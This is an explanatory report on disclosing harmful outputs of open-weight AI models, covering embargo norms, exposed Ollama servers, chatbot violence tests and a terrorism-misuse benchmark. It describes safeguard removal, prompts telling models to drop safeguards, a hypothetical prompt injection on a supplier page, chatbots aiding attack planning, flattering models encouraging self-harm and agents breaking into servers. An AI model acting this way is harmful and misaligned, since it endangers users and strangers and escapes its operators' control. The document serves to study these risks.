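# Publishing harmful outputs of open-weight AI models: risks, disclosure norms and responsibility

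## What are open-weight models, and what counts as behavioural data about them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers, government institutes, campaign groups and rival companies test these models and publish what they find. Some of it is harmful, such as instructions the model was supposed to withhold, abuse, dangerous medical advice and attacks on computer systems. Publishing such findings can warn people who rely on the model, but it can also show ill-intentioned readers what the model will do when its developer can no longer withdraw it. Security researchers have argued for decades about a similar problem in ordinary software, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

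### Weights, and what changes when a developer publishes them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the weights as billions of parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. When a developer trains a model to decline certain requests, the training adjusts the same weights that store its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so anyone who has the weights can alter the refusals.

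With a closed model, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or has authorised. Users send text to the model and get text back. The developer can monitor and filter this traffic, ban accounts, and change or retire the model at any time. CBS News reports that Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

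A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its control over the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the developer can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses come to light, decide who has access, or withdraw the model (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). The loss is permanent because people may already have copied the files, passed them on, or put them on unmonitored private machines. The published model keeps its training to refuse certain requests, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

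The same properties make these models useful. A hospital or law firm can run one without sending any data to the developer. A business can adapt one to a narrow task and build on it without fearing that the developer will change or discontinue it. Some safety research requires access to the weights. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified the work as an attack.

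Some open-weight models are too large to run on a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Most people who use a model of that size do so through a company with the right machines. Smaller models do run at home, and they improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated August 2025, includes the finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best systems from a year earlier or less.

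Open-weight and open-source mean different things, although companies and journalists often use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, requires developers to release the training software and all legally shareable training data as well as the parameters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the training data that the definition requires. Mozilla does point to a Swiss public consortium that published its weights, data and training code, but full release is rare among the models that people most want to test. An outsider who finds a harmful output in a typical open-weight model therefore cannot trace it to the training data that produced it. They can only prompt the model and record its outputs, or study the weights directly, which is slower and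 takes more skill.

### From the developer to the user

According to the announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and made every gain through post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. Z.ai knows what went into that training, can see requests that come through its own service, and can release a corrected version, but it cannot correct the copies of GLM-5.3 that other people already have.

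Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, hosts the files. A host can count downloads, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, listed about 410,000 for GLM-5.3 soon after the weights were released. Downloads do not show how many people use a model, because one company may download the files many times and one download may serve thousands of users. A host can remove a model's page, add a warning or require people to apply for access, but distributing the files does not let it see the prompts that people later type.

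An inference provider runs the weights on its own machines and sells access. The model table for *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) lists an older Z.ai model, GLM-4.7, both under its own name and as served by the American company Together. It also lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 twice, once as served by Fireworks. Because an inference provider handles every prompt and reply, it can keep logs, add filters and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can, but only for its own customers.

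A deployer puts the model to use in a product. For example, a recipe site for people with nut allergies gives the model standing instructions, connects it to a store of recipes, and can read what visitors ask. The site can also rewrite the instructions or switch to another model. The visitor sees a reply on a web page and may not know which model produced it or who is running that model. Someone who runs the downloaded weights on a private machine is provider, deployer and user at once, and nobody else can see or change anything.

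A published finding may apply only to the setup that was tested, because the same weights can behave differently behind a different filter or set of instructions. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts on how people report problems with AI systems. Developers said that to fix a problem, they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it, and the location. Most of the twelve reporting systems surveyed collected only the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

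### Behavioural data and its four levels of detail

Behavioural data are records or measurements of what a model does when somebody prompts or uses it. Examples include a single screenshot, a table of scores, and a harmful-output catalogue, which is an organised collection of cases in which a model produced harmful content or took a harmful action. The model's weights and training data are not behavioural data.

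Some of these data come from tests and some from real use, and the two support different conclusions. In a test, the researcher chooses the prompts and knows how many there were, so they can calculate a meaningful rate. AISI, for instance, gave each model 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts at each, and reported average success. But a test cannot establish how often people make such requests outside the laboratory, or whether harm follows. Records of real use provide some evidence about this, but they lack a reliable denominator because people report the replies that alarm them and not the ordinary ones. These records also contain the words of users who never agreed to publication. The developer of a closed model holds most of the records of its use, whereas records for an open-weight model are spread among inference providers and deployers, and if someone runs a private copy, they may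 be the only one with records of its use. Much of the public evidence about how open-weight models behave therefore has to come from tests.

Publications also differ in how much they reveal. For example, suppose the recipe site runs on a fictional model, Larch 2, with instructions never to recommend nuts, and a tester checks whether the model follows them.

| Level of detail | What the reader receives | The invented case |
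|---|---|---|
| Summary results | Rates, scores and general descriptions | Larch 2 recommended nuts in 12 of 200 replies, or 6% |
| Prompts | The above, with the questions put to the model | One question was "What can replace the cow's milk in this porridge?" |
| Prompts with outputs | The above, with the model's replies | The reply to that question was "Almond milk works well and keeps it creamy" |
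| Full reproduction instructions | Everything needed to repeat the result | The exact model file, the site's standing instructions word for word, the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring rule |

Each step lets a reader check more. The summary alone doesn't show whether the tester counted coconut as a nut. The replies do, and the full instructions let a sceptic rerun the whole test and perhaps get 2%. Nothing in the Larch 2 case could hurt anyone who reads it, but if the question were about a toxin instead of porridge, each added level of detail would also help a reader who wants the answer. With open weights, the most detailed level also stays useful for longer, because the file the tester used remains available unchanged.

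### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

The people who report such findings come from different professions and use different words for them. The broadest term Longpre and colleagues use is "flaw", which they define as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on a system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw doesn't require malice or harm. Larch 2's recommendation of almond milk is a flaw because it breaks the site's rule, even if only the tester sees it.

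An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, such as a visitor following the recipe and falling ill. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and Longpre and colleagues define a vulnerability in the same words. Safety engineers, who mostly worry about accidents, use the term "hazard", while security professionals, who usually have an attacker in mind, use "vulnerability". So an engineer would call Larch 2's habit a hazard to visitors with allergies, and a security team would call it a vulnerability if an outsider could deliberately cause the bad advice.

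The word used to describe a finding affects where the report goes. Of the twelve reporting systems in the survey, some accept only vulnerabilities, some accept only incidents, and a few accept everything. Google's programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities sends complaints about harmful content to a separate channel. A researcher who has a hundred harmful outputs but no victim or security breach to report may find that several of the obvious recipients consider the matter outside their scope.

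### Coordinated and full disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is one of the two main traditions for publishing a software security flaw. The person who finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, waits while the maker prepares a fix, and then publishes. This waiting period, called the embargo, varies in length. The researchers who found Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the design of computer processors, waited about seven months, while others have waited a week. Many researchers set a deadline to stop the maker from stalling. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days from the private notice, and publishes sooner if the fix comes out sooner. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the usual deadline is about seven days.

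An embargo is meant to give defenders time to fix a flaw before it is made public. Until a fix exists, ordinary users can do little with news of the flaw, but attackers can use it at once, including those too unskilled to have found it themselves.

Full disclosure means publishing the analysis of a flaw to everyone as early as possible. Its supporters doubt that secrecy helps defenders much. Several people often find the same flaw independently, and one of them may have been exploiting it for months. Customers who don't know about a flaw can't demand a fix or switch the affected feature off, and a maker that faces no public pressure has little reason to hurry. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. Locksmiths were already arguing in the nineteenth century about whether to discuss the weaknesses of locks in public.

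The choice between coordinated and full disclosure depends on guesses about timing. Coordinated disclosure works best when attackers don't yet know of the flaw and a fix will reach users promptly, while full disclosure looks better when attackers already know or the maker won't act. Capable models have begun to affect this choice for ordinary software, because a published fix can reveal the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reported that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Flaws in an open-weight model are also difficult to address because no fix can reach copies people have already downloaded.

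### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

The stakes of publishing harmful outputs depend partly on what the models can do. Analysts usually express an open-weight model's capability as a lag, meaning the number of months between its release and the release of the closed model it matches on some set of tests.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from short tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model must carry out an attack in many steps. In one 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer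 networks than tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

Stronger models have come out since. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, dates the release of Kimi K3 to 16 July and that of GLM-5.3 to 18 August. However, Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and the Artifacts Hub dates the release of its weights to 4 September. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before its weights, which were due at the end of the month. In October Meta released Muse Spark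 Open, which Lambert calls the strongest American open-weight model by some margin. Excluding Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, he counts more than twenty Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one.

The most recent estimate of the lag on cyber tasks comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in October and level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives a date in the first months of 2026, before two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, in April. AISI had warned in July that its own lag estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps, and on this evidence GLM-5.3 had not. It is less clear whether the gap has widened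 since July, because the two organisations used different tests and the new estimate falls within AISI's earlier range.

The lag looks shorter on general ability. Edwards and Emberson found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. A newer cyber test also suggests a narrow gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that the evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated networks. A DeepSeek model with public weights met 73% of the goals, compared with about 81% for an OpenAI model that only approved customers can use. However, the test had only two scenarios, and the gap was wider in the harder one, where DeepSeek met 21 of 31 goals and the OpenAI model met 27. Each attempt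 cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

These figures will all soon be out of date. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that a new closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had set a record on the general index that Edwards and Emberson used in May.

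## How does disclosing a flaw in an open-weight model differ from disclosing one in a closed model?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can fix a flaw while the person who found it keeps it private. The developer of a closed model can do this because it runs the model itself or through a few partners. The developer of an open-weight model is only one of many people and organizations with a copy of the weights. This difference affects how researchers find flaws, whom they tell, what a fix achieves, what publication reveals, and whether anyone can check the claim a year later.

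### Finding a flaw and giving notice

A researcher tests a closed model through an account. The developer can see the prompts, may mistake the test for an attack, and may close the account, which can leave the researcher in a dispute over the terms of service. When a request fails, it is often unclear whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. With open weights, the researcher can download the model, run it as often as the hardware allows, and examine its internal calculations. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best of its time. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect this wider pool of testers to make it more likely, but not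 certain, that someone will find harmful flaws.

When the developer of a closed model receives a report of a flaw, it can search its logs for earlier uses of the flaw by other people, which helps it judge how urgent the repair is. No one holds such logs for an open-weight model, so attackers can exploit a flaw unseen. The finder has to choose the length of an embargo without knowing how many others have already found the flaw, and the case for keeping quiet depends heavily on that.

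It is also simpler to notify the people affected by a flaw in a closed model. The finder writes to the developer, which can pass the report to any cloud company that sells access on its behalf. A flaw in an open-weight model concerns the developer, the site hosting the weights, the inference providers, everyone who has published a modified version, and the deployers. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and the finder will never learn who many of the deployers are.

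### What a repair can reach

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could only have published a corrected file and asked people to switch.

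The developer of a closed model can add a filter against the troublesome requests within hours, ban the accounts that exploit the flaw, and retrain the model later. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it off. Bengio and colleagues write that closed developers can roll out a fix to everyone, while open-weight developers cannot guarantee that anyone adopts theirs. A host can take down the old weights, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual misusers, but a determined person can still get a copy from someone who saved one.

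Well-meaning deployers have reasons to stay with the old version too. A company that has adapted a model to its own documents would have to repeat that work on the new version and test the result. Some companies chose open weights so that no developer could change the model their product runs on.

Ordinary software gives some idea of the delay. Many people run open-weight models with a free program called Ollama, and in 2026 the security company Cyera found that outsiders could read private data from the memory of Ollama servers. NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026) dates the fix to 25 February and Cyera's public disclosure to 5 May, ten weeks later. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet at that point. The estimate doesn't show how many had the fix, but any server without it was still vulnerable when the details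 came out. Installing the fix didn't change the models on the server, whereas replacing a model is a bigger step because the new one may answer customers differently.

### An illustrative calculation

Let N be the number of deployments with a flaw, and a the share that someone has corrected by the time the finder publishes. The number still exposed is then

exposed deployments = N(1 − a)

Suppose, for illustration, that N is 1,000 and the finder publishes 90 days after notifying the developer. If the model is closed and the developer has fixed it centrally, a is 1 and no deployments are exposed. If the model is open-weight and 30% of deployers have moved to the corrected version, a is 0.3 and 700 deployments are exposed.

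In the open-weight case, only 300 deployments had the fix when the flaw was published, compared with all 1,000 in the closed case. The other 700 deployers went three months without knowing about the flaw and were still vulnerable when it was published. A longer embargo helps only while adoption keeps rising. If another 90 days raised the share from 30% to 40%, 100 more deployments would have the fix before publication, but the remaining 600 deployers would go uninformed for twice as long.

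Secrecy also slows adoption of the corrected version. A deployer who is never told about the flaw sees a new version with a routine list of improvements, and has little reason to spend a week testing it. If the developer instead announces on day 30 that the old version has a serious flaw, without giving details, and this raises adoption to 60% by day 90, then 400 deployments are exposed instead of 700. These numbers are also invented, but they show why an open-weight developer might split the embargo, announcing early that a flaw exists and how serious it is while holding back the prompts and outputs. The early announcement carries a risk, because it alerts attackers that there is something to look for. Releasing the corrected version carries a risk too, because anyone with both files can compare how they behave, much as GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published Firefox fixes.

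The formula counts every deployment equally, so it can overstate or understate how many users remain exposed. If the 300 deployments that update include the big inference providers, and those providers serve 90% of the model's users, at most 10% of users remain exposed. If the 300 are mostly run by hobbyists, nearly all users may still be exposed.

It also assumes that the deployer wants the repair. That is reasonable when the flaw hurts the deployer or its customers, as with Larch 2's almond milk, but not when the flaw is that the model will help with a crime. The concern then is people who would deliberately keep the old file, and they need only one copy. For them, *a* stays at zero however long the finder waits, so an embargo can only allow time for defences outside the model, such as better screening by companies that sell dangerous materials.

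### Machines that nobody supervises

How large N might be and how many of its deployers a warning could reach are partly empirical questions. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by the security company SentinelOne with the internet-scanning company Censys, reports on a 293-day scan for computers running Ollama that were open to the whole internet. By default the program accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on, but the owner can change this with one setting. The researchers recorded which models each exposed machine offered, what those models could do and, where the machine revealed it, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). They collected 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines in 130 countries.

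According to a Reuters report on the study, carried by Newsmax, the researchers could see the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That is just under 2% of all the models, but the prompts of the other three quarters are unknown. The 7.5% figure covers instructions, so it doesn't measure how often anyone received a harmful reply. SentinelLABS separately counted 201 machines with standard prompts that told the model to drop its safeguards, and considers this a minimum because it could count only the prompts it could see.

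Data on who runs these machines suggests that many deployers would be hard to warn. Some 56% of the machines were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet connections, where there is usually no security department to contact. SentinelLABS could not classify the network type of another 19%, and notes that security teams can often see activity without being able to identify who is responsible. Nobody can remotely switch off a home computer the way a cloud company can switch off a customer's machine.

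A campaign to warn operators could concentrate on about 23,000 of the 175,108 machines. These 13% appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, while more than a third of the machines appeared only once. However, an observation shows only that a scan found a machine, and one that is always on may be observed often but have few users.

The study did not measure how quickly operators replace a flawed model, so we can't use it to estimate a. It also left out private machines that the internet cannot reach and most commercial inference providers, which together may account for far more use than the machines it found. It does show that many deployments have operators whom no developer could notify. When Reuters asked Meta about developers' responsibility for abuse of their open models and how people might report concerns, a spokesperson declined to answer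 and pointed to the company's protection tools and its guide to responsible use.

### How companies answered a test of their chatbots

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, tested ten popular chatbots between November and December 2025, with researchers posing as 13-year-old boys planning violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of responses across 18 scenarios and discouraged the plan in 12%. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the plan in 76%.

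CNN and CCDH published their test on 11 March 2026. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the issue. Google said the test had used an older model that no longer powered Gemini, and that in an internal review its current model had responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts (Malay Mail, *‘Happy shooting!’*, 2026). OpenAI called the methods flawed and misleading, but said it had since upgraded its model to strengthen the safeguards (tportal, *'Sretno i sigurno pucanje!'*, a Croatian summary of the Guardian's coverage). Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers that all conversations are fictional (IBTimes UK, *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*).

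If the companies' accounts are right, disclosure worked as it should for these closed models. Several of the systems had changed by the time the public read about them, and no user had to install anything. But outsiders have only the companies' word for much of this. Google replied that the model CCDH tested was out of date, which may well be true. Anyone can put the same questions to today's Gemini, but nobody outside Google can retest the December 2025 version to confirm or challenge CCDH's result. Retesting might have resolved weaknesses in the study, whose findings Gizmodo considered limited in scope and statistical rigour.

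The same pattern appeared in November, when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, reported that its investigators had obtained feasible attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in April. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), they ran the experiment once with each chatbot, did not disclose which one produced which result, and shared their findings with the companies on request. All four companies said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. One run per chatbot is not enough to establish a failure rate to compare with a later one, and because the results were not matched to chatbots, the public cannot tell what any particular company needed to fix.

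CNN and CCDH tested chatbot services, but several developers in their sample, including Meta, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, have also published model weights. Tportal describes the system behind Meta AI as Meta's Llama model, and Llama was the most common model family on the machines that SentinelLABS scanned. Meta could change its own chatbot in a day, but if the weakness was in the weights and the downloadable versions shared it, that change would not have fixed the copies on those machines. No one appears to have tested whether the downloadable versions shared the weakness.

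### Checking the claim later

A reported flaw is easier to verify in an open-weight model than in a closed one. The tested version stays available, anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the test, and the developer cannot stop the testing by closing a researcher's account.

In the Larch 2 example, the tester's 12 bad replies in 200 are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 10%. Suppose a sceptic runs the same file 2,000 times and counts 40 bad replies, or 2%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Perhaps the first tester counted coconut as a nut, or the second used different standing instructions. Because they have the same file, they can change one thing at a time and rerun the test until the figures agree.

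If Larch 2 were a closed model that its developer had updated between the two tests, the 2% result could mean that the first tester had made a mistake, or that the developer had fixed most of the flaw. The published transcripts wouldn't settle it, because they are only the tester's record of what the old model wrote, and nobody could rerun the test on that model. Some developers keep dated versions of closed models available for a while, so findings can be checked until those versions are retired. A developer could also keep old versions running for approved auditors after withdrawing them from the public, which would let the auditors check a disputed finding without exposing ordinary users to the flaw.

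Repeating a test on open weights takes care, even with full reproduction instructions. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so individual replies won't always match, and the comparison should be of how often the flaw appears. People also compress models to fit them on cheaper machines, storing each weight less precisely, which can alter the model's behaviour. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the model formats it observed used only 4 bits per weight, and 19% used 16. A researcher who tests the full-precision file may therefore get slightly different results from those produced by the versions most of these machines run.

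Open weights remain available after a flaw is disclosed, which helps attackers as well as sceptics who want to check the finding. If a transcript of the failure is published with the file name and settings, any reader can reproduce the failure the same day. A transcript from a closed model is mostly a historical record once the developer has retired that version.

### Flaws that several models share

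The descendants of an open-weight model often share its flaws. Developers and hobbyists make new models by training an existing one a little further, compressing it, or combining it with another, and most of what the original learned carries over. For example, Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base, so a weakness from the base's training could be present in both. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who build an open-weight model into their own systems inherit its flaws. SentinelLABS found that the same three model families led its rankings however it counted, and that 48% of the machines used one compressed format. It worries that a flaw in how models in that format process text could affect a large part of the network at once.

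Models derived from the original may not inherit its flaw, though. Further training can remove a flaw or create one, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless-looking training can weaken a model's safeguards. A finding about the original is a good reason to test the models derived from it, but it doesn't replace those tests.

Unrelated models can share a flaw because their developers train on overlapping web text, use similar designs, and teach refusals by similar methods, so what the models learn may have similar gaps. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to identify vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. Attackers can experiment on the open-weight model in private for as long as they like, then try what they found against the closed model. If they had experimented on the closed model from the start, its developer would have had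 a better chance of noticing.

Someone who publishes a flaw in an open-weight model because its developer can't recall the copies may also be publishing an unrepaired flaw in several closed models, whose developers could have fixed it within days. Telling those developers first makes sense even if an embargo would do little for the open-weight model's own users. Conversely, when a closed developer repairs its service and then publishes a full account of the flaw, its own customers are protected, but deployers of an open-weight model with the same weakness learn of it at the same time as potential attackers. An embargo can cover several organizations with the same flaw, as the one on Meltdown and Spectre did with processor makers, but the slowest of them tends to set its length.

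### How far the comparison with cryptography holds

Researchers who break a cryptographic method, which keeps data secret or proves that nobody has altered it, usually tell the affected parties, give them a fixed time to act, and then publish everything, including working code. This procedure looks promising for open-weight models because fixing a cryptographic method differs from repairing a company's product. The method is public, thousands of organisations build it into their own systems, and its inventor can't withdraw it.

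A good test case is SHA-1, a method for turning any file into a short fingerprint. Its security depended on nobody being able to produce two different files with the same fingerprint. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced such a pair. Far too many organisations used SHA-1 for the researchers to warn each privately, so they announced the result publicly and held back the code for 90 days. There was no patch for SHA-1 itself, so each organisation had to replace it with a stronger method.

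This is close to the split embargo described above, and much of the reasoning also applies to flaws that harm a model's own deployers or their customers. The finder can announce the flaw, point to a safer version, and publish the details later. The deadline gives deployers a reason to update quickly. If 30% of 1,000 deployments have updated, the situation is much the same whether the rest are running an old fingerprint method or an old model.

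The comparison with software security fails when the flaw is that a model helps people do harm. A bank that stops accepting SHA-1 fingerprints is safe from forged ones, whatever code the forger has. But the likely victim of an attack planned with an open-weight model has probably never run that model and can't protect themselves by updating it, and the attacker running it wants the flaw. Defence has to come from others, perhaps companies that make DNA to order, which could screen their customers' requests but may need years to set that up. A 90-day deadline puts useful pressure on a software maker to finish a patch, but it doesn't help a city that has no defence to install. People who work on dangerous pathogens have generally been warier than cryptographers about discussing weaknesses openly, partly because biological weaknesses are so hard to patch. Their caution may be the better precedent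 for findings of this kind.

The two fields also differ in what counts as proof. Two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint prove the flaw, and anyone can check them in seconds. Showing that a model has a flaw usually depends on failure rates and judgement, as with the coconut in the Larch 2 test, and a developer can dispute in good faith whether a 2% failure rate is a flaw at all. Fixes to a model are also harder to verify. Organisations leaving SHA-1 could move to well-studied replacements, but a developer that retrains a model can show only that it passes the tests the old one failed, not that the weakness has gone.

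These differences strengthen the case for finding flaws before the weights are public. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access before release, or releasing a model to progressively larger groups. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release because it lets developers change their plans and safeguards in response to what they see. Kimi K3 had a brief period of this kind in July 2026, between its release and the publication of its weights, when Moonshot could still have changed the model for everyone who used it. The British and American institutes' preliminary assessment appeared during that period.

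## Does publishing harmful outputs help attackers or protect users?

Publishing a harmful output can both help attackers and protect users, and the balance depends largely on the kind of harm the output could cause. A model might explain how to make a poison, encourage a lonely teenager to hurt himself, or obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. These cases differ in who could misuse the disclosure and who could be protected by it.

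### Three kinds of finding

Some outputs help the user harm somebody else, for example by explaining how to build a weapon. In these cases the user wants the output, and a warning does little to protect the victim, who has usually never used the model.

Other outputs, such as bad medical advice, encouragement to self-harm, and steady agreement with a delusion, harm the person using the model. If warned, that person, or a parent or school acting for them, can choose a different model. Publishing the conversation rarely gives anyone a new ability. But journalists have long left methods out of reports on suicide because vulnerable readers may copy them, and it makes sense to leave them out of published transcripts too.

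Other weaknesses also let an outsider misdirect an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a payment account. In a prompt injection, the outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read. Suppose the recipe site lets Larch 2 order ingredients, and a supplier hides an instruction on its product page for any AI system to order forty crates of almonds. This would harm the site and its visitors. The site can switch models or have an employee approve large orders, but if somebody publishes the exact wording that worked, other suppliers can copy it.

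A single conversation can belong to more than one group, because it can contain both instructions that endanger strangers and encouragement that may harm the user first. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the American counterterrorism research centre NCITE, was more worried about chatbots encouraging users than about the information they supply, according to a report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026). He imagined a cheerful chatbot congratulating someone with no other social contact on a plan to build a bomb.

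### The case that publication adds little

The main argument for publishing freely is that it gives attackers nothing they couldn't get themselves, since anyone can download an open-weight model and ask it for harmful outputs. The developer of a tool for removing safeguards takes a similar view of the models themselves, comparing AI to a search engine in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

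Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this kind of reasoning in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that the danger of releasing weights should be measured by marginal risk, the harm that open-weight models add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. In their six-step framework, the analyst names the threat, estimates how large it was without open models, and considers how well existing defences dealt with it. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how hard that risk is to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some of the steps.

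The framework has a different baseline when applied to publishing outputs, because the model is already public and counts as an existing tool. The marginal risk of a catalogue of outputs is only what it adds for someone who could also run the model, which may be very little.

Publishing can still be a bad idea when it helps attackers only a little, because it may help defenders even less. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that publishing helps attackers less when they would have learned the information anyway or can't apply it. It helps defenders more when the information is new to them, an effective solution exists, and the solution can spread easily. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defence because the maker can write a patch and customers can install it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming the same about AI research,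 since some misuse exploits weaknesses in society that nobody can patch.

Dangerous help is a hard case on this account. Potential victims cannot use a transcript of weapon instructions to protect themselves, so even a small gain for attackers may outweigh the gain for defenders. The argument from availability also applies to defenders. The developer, a sceptical journalist or a government laboratory can download the model and produce the outputs just as an attacker can, so they also need a published copy less.

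### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

The answer depends partly on how readily models give dangerous help and how much that help adds to what a web search provides. In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, announced a benchmark to measure both. The pilot, published on 1 July 2026, covered 27 models and nearly 2,500 graded responses. Each question was asked in English with no follow-up, and the questions covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the group's list.

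The models refused fully in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, which the group calls hedged compliance. A tester who read only the opening of each response would have counted 72% as refusals. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of requests in three other weapon categories. An attacker can therefore learn where a model's safeguards are weak even from summary results.

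About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The group ran equivalent searches to see what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded the difference. Kapoor and colleagues found that many studies lacked this comparison. It still involves judgement about how long to search, because a longer search finds more and leaves less for the model to add. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) also reports that the group weighted the help by severity, because a model that refuses most requests can still do a lot of damage with the ones it answers.

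The pilot's scores are hard to use for choosing a chatbot. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports that Claude scored 98 out of 100, Gemini 90, ChatGPT 86 and Grok 83. But the testers used a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the lightest consumer settings for the others, so some of Claude's lead could come from that difference.

Two safeguard-stripped models in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Falcon3, an open-weight model, ranked among the safest, so safety in the pilot did not depend simply on whether a model was open or closed. CBS News likewise found that open and closed models had similar scores in the group's second run, which appeared in October.

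In that much larger run, the group tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, using 627 questions, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Infobae's *Un informe revela que solo 2 de 134 modelos de IA superaron* (2026), which relays WIRED's coverage, reports more than 200 requests, each put in three ways. The testers declared themselves terrorists, described the activity as clandestine, or claimed to be safety researchers. The two counts agree if there were 209 requests, since three versions of each would make 627 questions.

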